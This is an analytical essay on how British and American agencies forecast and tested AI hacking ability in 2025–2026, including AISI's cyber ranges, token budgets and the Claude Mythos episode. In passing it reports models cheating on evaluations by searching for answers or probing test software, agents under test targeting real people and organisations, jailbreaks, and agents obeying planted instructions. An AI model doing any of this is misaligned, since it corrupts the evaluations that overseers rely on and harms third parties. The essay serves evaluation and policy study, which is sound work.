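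The statement is evidence that the NCSC had changed its mind about the pace, but it contains no data, so it is weak evidence about the pace itself. As CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* pointed out, the agencies cited no classified sources, and public experts had been giving similar warnings for months. The statement was also a call to action for company boards, and an agency that wants companies to update their systems has a reason to sound urgent. The statement is harder to score than the forecast it superseded because it uses no probability terms and does not specify what would happen within months.

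Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the warning, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The record number of fixes supports the NCSC's judgement that AI would help find flaws. At the launch of the agency's annual review on 3 November, Horne said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

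The NCSC's own incident counts fell. *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* (Quinn) reports that the agency dealt with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 as nationally significant. For the following year, *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives 337 incidents that needed the agency's support and 80 of national significance. Unless the NCSC changed its definitions, nationally significant incidents fell by about 60 percent in the first full year after it called an AI-driven increase almost certain. This does not refute the forecast, because attacks might have fallen further without AI and the forecast period had not ended. But a reader who looked only at these counts in August 2026 would have thought the NCSC had overestimated the threat.

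### The attacks of autumn 2026

That changed on 24 November, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that attackers were using agents built for authorised security testing, and running them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that organisations in several sectors reported incidents, some of which caused downtime.

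The report matches several of the May 2025 judgements. The volume of attacks rose, but neither the techniques nor the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. As forecast, attackers without their own models used commercial and open ones. The FBI also warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using the most prominent of the tools.

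There is less evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws faster. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited had already shrunk to days and would almost certainly shrink further. The Five Eyes agencies said in June 2026 that AI was shortening that time, and in November the NCSC wrote that an agent could find a forgotten key or an unprotected service "in minutes". These are officials' descriptions of a trend, and measurements of the interval would be a better test.

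The NCSC also seems to have recognised the rise late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had seen no increase in exploitation to match the large number of newly found flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said a marked rise had begun in September. The two statements may refer to different things, because the autumn attacks did not depend on newly found flaws. But the NCSC learns about many attacks from the victims, who may take weeks to discover and report a break-in, so it can be slow to notice even attacks in Britain.

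### Abilities and attacks

The judgement about full automation concerns attacks that are fully automated, run from end to end, and advanced. None of the events described here met all three conditions. The espionage campaign was arguably advanced, but people approved its main steps. The attacks of autumn 2026 were highly automated, but they exploited old weaknesses and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. In some, the agents only gained a foothold that a person or another agent could use later. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. No human attacker was directing them, but most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

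The NCSC's statement that "the development" of such attacks was unlikely could refer to the ability to carry one out or to an actual attack on a real victim. The evidence about ability is stronger. On 1 December 2026 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* says the agency was responding to two models having solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AISI. If the forecast was about ability, that result counts against it, provided the test resembles a well-defended network.

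This test result, like AISI's earlier ones for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, shows what a model can do when given the task. A real attack also requires an attacker with access to the model and a reason to use it, and the target's defenders may respond. Companies restrict their strongest models partly to keep them from attackers, so the attacks officials see can lag well behind the abilities testers measure. CyberScoop puts open models about six to eight months behind the leading ones. A good test therefore gives a cyber agency early warning of what ordinary attackers may be able to do within the year.

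A fully automated advanced attack tomorrow would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong, because events that analysts call unlikely should happen about three times in ten. At 30 percent, the NCSC would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the attack happened and 0.09 if it did not. A rival forecast of 70 percent would look better after the attack, but the attack would favour it by only 70 to 30, or a little over two to one. Checking whether events the NCSC calls "unlikely" happen too often would require dozens of such judgements, but the 2025 assessment contains only one.

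The direction of the agency's revisions is somewhat better evidence of systematic error. Forecasters who take account of everything they know should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. The NCSC moved towards expecting faster progress in May 2025, in June 2026 and again in December. But three revisions are few, and the last two were public warnings rather than formal assessments.

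The NCSC's newest forecasts cannot settle the matter, because they cover different events from the 2025 judgement that critical systems might become more vulnerable. The NCSC now thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) also reports a separate forecast, again "highly likely" by 2028, that attackers will use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure systems. Under standards from the PHIA, the office that oversees British intelligence analysts' methods, analysts should explain how new judgements differ from earlier ones. Outsiders could measure the change if analysts also answered some of the same questions, worded the same way, in each forecast.

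### What the authors could have known

The espionage campaign had not happened by May 2025, so nobody could have used it as evidence then. Anthropic was also better placed than any government to notice it, because the attackers were using its product. Even Anthropic's earlier report of attackers using Claude, in which people still directed the work closely, covered findings from June.

The NCSC had public evidence that AI agents were improving quickly. METR had published its first time horizon study in March 2025. Extending its trend gives a horizon of about six hours by November 2026, long enough for an agent to do a large part of a day's work without help. METR's tasks were mostly software work rather than intrusions, and a long task is not necessarily a complete attack. Still, the trend was a reason to expect more automation than the NCSC described. Extrapolating it would not have prevented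 the whole error, because progress then sped up.

The assessment names no models and gives no test scores, so readers cannot tell whether its authors had tested current models or seen unreleased ones. McFadden's remark suggests that at least part of it began as a secret paper, which analysts may have finished some time before May. It is therefore unclear whether the authors lacked access to the frontier, relied on old information or judged the evidence cautiously.

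The warning about technical surprise does not make up for this. Its advice to leave a margin for error was good, but it gave no indication of whether to expect faster or slower progress. If the forecasters expected mostly faster progress than predicted, they should already have raised their 25 to 35 percent for full automation. If they thought surprises could go either way, the warning did not help readers choose between preparing for more automation and preparing for less.

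The belief that attackers would need skilled people lasted well after the assessment. In spring 2026, The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quoted the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, on the danger of AI used by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". By December the agency was basing its warning on what models had done in AISI's tests.

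## Britain's AI Security Institute

The hacking tests behind the NCSC's warning of December 2026 came from another part of the British government, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has technical staff, money and early access to many of the strongest models, so it is much closer to the research frontier than most public bodies. Even so, AI progress in hacking outpaced AISI's estimates twice within six months. AISI also found that its standard tests understated what the newest models could do because the tests stopped the models too early.

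### Access by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of an international summit at Bletchley Park where AI companies agreed to let government testers examine models before release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month a minister told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By mid-2026, according to its website, it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

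Companies also switch off some of the filters that stop public versions of their models from helping with cyberattacks, so that AISI can test the models without them. But AISI's access is uneven. Its researchers could not read the full reasoning of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of whether models break the rules of tests.

AISI has no legal power to demand any of this. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was already worried in 2024 by reports that some developers had not handed over models as agreed at Bletchley. The next government promised to give AISI a basis in law, but SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening its voluntary work with developers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's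 *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

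The weakness of voluntary access had become clear that September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the latest models.

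*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption in AISI's access at 17 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an estimate that is 17 days out of date is only about 10% too low. The more serious problem was that a foreign government could end AISI's access with a request, and AISI had no power under British law to require it.

AISI has a direct route to ministers. On 29 November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day. In the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said his position also drew on conversations with the companies, including Anthropic,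 and that some people there wanted governments to intervene, so it is hard to tell how much of his view came from the government's own testers.

### Timed tasks and simulated networks

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. The first is a suite of 96 self-contained tasks, in which a model must break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden string of characters. The easiest would suit a data analyst with no security training, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

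AISI uses the results to calculate a time horizon, as METR does for software tasks, but it focuses on an 80 percent success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

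AISI's publications give different estimates of how long the 32 steps would take a human expert. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its paper on the ranges, gives 14 hours, but AISI's later posts give about 20. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that difference equals nearly two and a half months of AI progress. Counting steps can also mislead, because some take much longer than others. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours, or 43 percent.

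### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks in the other suite. No model could do any of those tasks before April 2025.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of the range, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Most runs therefore stopped not far beyond the point that Opus 4.6 typically reached. The best run may matter more than the average to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

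In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With samples this small, even if both versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the second would have outscored the first by at least as much nearly one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

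A government that relied on the April report would have had an outdated view within weeks, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model. AISI could correct its view because Anthropic gave it the newer checkpoint.

### The estimates of progress

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

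Horizons that double every eight months would grow by a factor of 1.7 over the six months from November to May, and horizons that double every 4.7 months would grow by a factor of 2.4. Both factors were too low, but AISI could not say by how much, because its test was too easy for the new models. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

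AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed within a narrow range, from 4.1 to 5.0 months. This check can show whether one unusual model has distorted a trend, but not whether the trend will continue, and the next models outpaced the estimate.

AISI did not present its fitted curve as a prediction, so calling it a failed forecast is a little harsh. But AISI tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, which requires assumptions about the future. Both surprises were in the direction expected from distance, although AISI was not particularly far from the frontier. Two surprises are too few to establish a pattern. They also came during an acceleration that surprised many kinds of forecasters, and early access to one model does not reveal how good the next will be.

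### Why cheap tests understate long tasks

Part of the error came from how AISI ran its tests. When measuring time horizons, it allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. A model working on a long problem uses tokens to try commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. If it reaches the limit before finishing, AISI records a failure.

AISI knew that the cap made models look weaker but kept it for two reasons. It had tested older models under the same limit, so keeping it made the results comparable. The newest models also succeeded so often without the cap that AISI could not calculate a horizon from its existing tasks.

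AISI described the effect of larger budgets in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security firm Irregular, and in *More compute, more capability*, which followed that summer. The table combines their main results.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours at 50 million |
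| Horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million |
| Success rate in AISI's example of a possible gain | 5% at 2 million | 30% at 50 million |

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because it is longer than the longest task in the suite, so it depends on extending a fitted curve. Other results do not depend on such a curve. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In the paper on the ranges, raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

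A token cap understates capability most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 of METR's and found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would take, in some fits almost in proportion. If the relationship is proportional and a 20-hour task requires 30 million tokens, each hour of human work requires 1.5 million, and a cap of 2.5 million covers about an hour and 40 minutes. A ten-minute task fits easily within that cap, but a model will fail a 20-hour task, however capable it is, unless it uses far fewer tokens. Some models do. Mythos Preview, for example, solved tasks of eight hours and more within the cap.

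The cap also makes progress look slower. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit understates their ability more. For models released over the year before the summer study, the frontier trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, though the 60 percent and 4.7-month figures cover different periods.

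Extra tokens improve models' scores on some tasks much more than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They found that larger token budgets brought large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity, but on the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A low score under a small budget can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it ran out of tokens, and a tester has to raise the budget to find out which.

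Raising the 2.5-million-token cap costs little per attempt. In the March study, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model, a small sum for an institute with £66 million a year. Costs rise with more models and much longer tasks. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens. Even so, lack of money does not explain the cap. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is looking for ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

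Attackers can afford large token budgets too. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. An official therefore learns little about what criminals could do with a model from a test that stops it after 2.5 million tokens.

### Where the tests may overstate ability

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The models also start with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

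A small token budget understates how well a model can perform in the simulation, while the absence of defenders may lead readers to overstate what the same performance would achieve outside it. These errors concern different things, so they do not cancel out. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and live defences, which would let it measure the effect of defenders directly.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or probing the test software for the answer. Every model AISI examined for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published tests by hand and know of no results inflated by successful cheating, but they expect better models to find methods that are harder to detect.

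AISI's testers have also underestimated models in practice. In July 2026, agents under test used their internet access to target real people and organisations to an extent that AISI "did not anticipate". AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it had not reconsidered the risk of open access quickly enough as models improved.

### How far open models trail

AISI can also estimate when abilities now confined to a few companies will reach everyone else. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

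In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI based the new estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks, but on cyber ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gave the cyber range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also noted that the true lag could be slightly shorter, because it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

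Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a lag close to the upper end of AISI's estimate. In late July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. It was well behind the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* judged the results consistent with AISI's earlier range. However, a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capabilities, discusses the same assessment and concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into weakly defended company networks without human help.

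AISI warned against adding the four-to-seven-month lag to the announcement date of Mythos Preview, which would put an open model of similar ability between August and November 2026. It did so because its comparison covered closed models only up to February, before the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The estimate also leaves out any further lead that the companies held in private, which AISI can measure only when a company lets it test an unreleased model.

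## The United States and Claude Mythos, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that outpaced AISI's estimates of hacking ability, came from an American company, but the US government was poorly prepared for it. Some officials knew about the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. In June, others responsible for protecting federal networks still had no access to it and no instructions. Distance from the research frontier explains part of this, but the government had also fallen out with Anthropic and had given its own testing centre, CAISI, little money or authority.

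### What White House advisers said in August 2025

On 9 August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) identifies him as a technology investor and the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full, he disputed the prediction that one model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become superintelligent. He pointed out that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another. He also called apocalyptic predictions of job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

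Sacks did not deny that AI was improving, and he warned that the situation could change. His main claim has held up fairly well, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack within weeks of Mythos Preview. But similar scores among the leaders do not show how fast they are all improving, because five companies can be level while each doubles its models' time horizons every few months.

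Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, went further and wrote that the idea of AGI arriving soon had been disproven. The essay *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* compares this to hearing a warning about Covid in November 2019 and dismissing it in February 2020 because nobody you know has caught it. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* had predicted that GPT-5's disappointing reception would mislead policymakers into thinking AI was slowing down, although METR's time horizons were still rising.

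METR's figures were public, so the advisers did not need secret information to see the trend. Sacks was also close to the industry. The posts were political arguments, not formal estimates, so they are weak evidence of what the intelligence agencies believed at the time, but they do show that people close to the president saw little urgency.

### The break with Anthropic

In a contract dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026, Anthropic wanted an assurance that its models would not be used in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote that the administration "will not do business with them again!" Hegseth also sought to declare the company a supply chain risk, which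 no government had done to an American firm before. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge blocked the president's order, according to Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

The quarrel, which was not about the models' capabilities, separated much of the government from the company that was about to announce the strongest hacking model yet, and the government had created that distance itself.

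### Warnings and announcement

While the dispute was in court, Anthropic privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported on 29 March. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The warnings gave some officials at least nine days' notice of the announcement, though Axios did not name them or say when the warnings had begun.

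In mid-April Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the administration, saying "The government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic was suing the Defense Department and had an obvious interest in looking cooperative. But Axios's sources included government officials, so Anthropic is not the only source for the claim.

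Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, among them Amazon, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, to find and fix flaws in their software. Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said one always had to ask whether Anthropic's warnings were a tactic, but judged this one "more on the real side". Boak and O'Brien could already cite AISI's independent test results on 17 April, ten days after the announcement. American officials who doubted Anthropic's claims could check them against a British report.

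Clark predicted that other companies would have similar models within a few months and that Chinese open-weight models would follow in 12 to 18 months. The first prediction soon came true with GPT-5.5. The Chinese models may arrive sooner than he predicted, because by late July the Chinese model Kimi K3 could apparently break into weakly defended networks without help. Even people inside the leading companies can underestimate how quickly others will catch up.

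### Who had access

By 16 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had met bank executives and encouraged them to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses, Cyber Daily reported, citing Bloomberg. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the next day. The president had tried to ban Anthropic from federal agencies two months earlier.

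Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* describes complaints in June from five people familiar with the matter. The intelligence agencies already had the model, but many chief information officers, who run their agencies' computer systems, did not, and those who hoped to get it had no guidance on how to use it. "Nobody briefed us," one person said. Another described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. The sources blamed the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, which did not comment. Anthropic itself had briefed the information officers in early May.

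All five spoke anonymously, and they did not entirely agree. One said the White House office had lobbied for wider access in some cases, and that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw it reported and decide what to do about it. Several information officers were already working with private firms to speed up repairs without waiting for the model.

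### Senator Warner's account

The most dramatic claim about Mythos came from the part of the government with the best access. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Economist printed the remark, and social media users turned it into a story about an AI hacking the NSA.

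That version was false. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Mythos had attacked the systems in an authorised test. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, said he had quoted Warner accurately but that the line had lost crucial context as it spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

Even in context, the claim is hard to assess. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* notes that no government agency has publicly confirmed it or disclosed which systems were involved. Reports also differ on what "almost all" refers to. In that article it means the systems on which the government tested the model, while Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* applies it to the systems that the NSA and Cyber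 Command manage. Breaking into nine out of ten systems chosen for a test would be alarming, but it would not show that nine tenths of all classified networks were open to attack. The significance of the result also depends on whether the model started inside the networks, as it does in AISI's simulations, and whether anyone was defending them.

Warner was repeating a private conversation while arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, so he had a reason to choose the most striking version. The Next Web (2026) notes that nobody disputes the underlying ability, which AISI had measured. But AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, and Warner's sentence implies that it would. The NSA had access to the model, so if the sentence exaggerates, it is probably because a technical result was shortened to one line as it passed from the testers to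 a general, a senator and the public.

### Export controls

The next day, 12 June, Mythos went offline for everyone. The administration had issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers. The directive was issued in response to a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, that Amazon had reported. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* found that government and industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action. One source thought a common severity scale might have made the controls unnecessary.

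CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director had been briefed on the model's abilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that this work had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access, and by July the government had agreed to a wide release. OpenAI went through a similar negotiation over GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", while the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

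### Surprised, or told and unprepared?

The table shows when different parts of the government learned about the model.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they had | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | Some senior officials | Private warnings | Anthropic |
| Early May | Agencies' chief information officers | Briefings | Anthropic |
| By early June | Intelligence agencies | The model itself | Anthropic, as a selected user |
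| By 11 June | Head of the NSA | Results of attacks on classified systems | An authorised government test |
| Days before 12 June | CAISI | Test results | Its own staff |

Senior officials learned about Mythos before the public did, from the company that had built it, so distance alone does not explain the trouble. The worst delays came later and inside the government, where some agencies were using the model while others could not find out whether they were allowed to. For April to June, the evidence favours the view that the government had been told but was not organised to act.

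But nine days, or even several weeks, is too little time to hire testers or agree on what counts as a dangerous jailbreak. That work had to start in 2025, when Sacks and Krishnan were dismissing the more urgent forecasts. The government had also reduced its own ability to prepare. Trump had scrapped a Biden administration rule that made companies share their safety test results, including those on jailbreaks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had lost about 1,000 people, a third of its staff, to budget cuts, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*.

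Distance therefore helps explain why the government had no plan in March, but it was slow to make one after the warnings because it was poorly organised. Distance also varied within the government. The NSA was testing the strongest model in existence while officials in other departments were relying on a briefing from its maker.

### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI was the obvious body to coordinate the response, because it was the companies' main point of contact for testing. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, because it includes a $10 million loan spread over two years. By its estimate, AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Institute for Progress, a think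 tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI plan.

CAISI did have expertise. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But the companies' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found less but doesn't prove it, since the companies decide what to include and CAISI may have reported findings in private.

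CAISI also kept losing its leaders. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. By then its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

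Burns's removal shows how fear of capture can increase a government's distance from the research frontier. The White House avoided a possible bias towards Anthropic but lost a director with inside knowledge of the company just as it needed to understand the company's model.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff would soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Supporters thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The export-control episode, in which the centre's tests had little influence, lends some support to their view. But reporting to the White House may also make it harder for the centre to deliver unwelcome results.

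### What CAISI published

CAISI's best-known report came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
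- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.
- Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their way.
- One American model cost 35 percent less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

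Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called it a "political hit piece" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware, but NIST did not allege either in the findings it listed. Lutnick's triumphant tone was a better reason for suspicion, and so was the choice of subject, because the president's AI plan had instructed CAISI to study Chinese models.

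NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, was CAISI's next major report on DeepSeek and is a good test of whether the agency bent its results to suit the government. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, a finding that an agency wanting only to disparage DeepSeek could have left out.

The same report shows that government testing can add to what a developer publishes. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on the tests that CAISI had selected before seeing the results. The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

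| Benchmark | Availability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | Public | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | Public | 74% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages | Private to CAISI | 44% | 60% |

CAISI combined such scores using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, assumes that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)), and finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent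 of the time.

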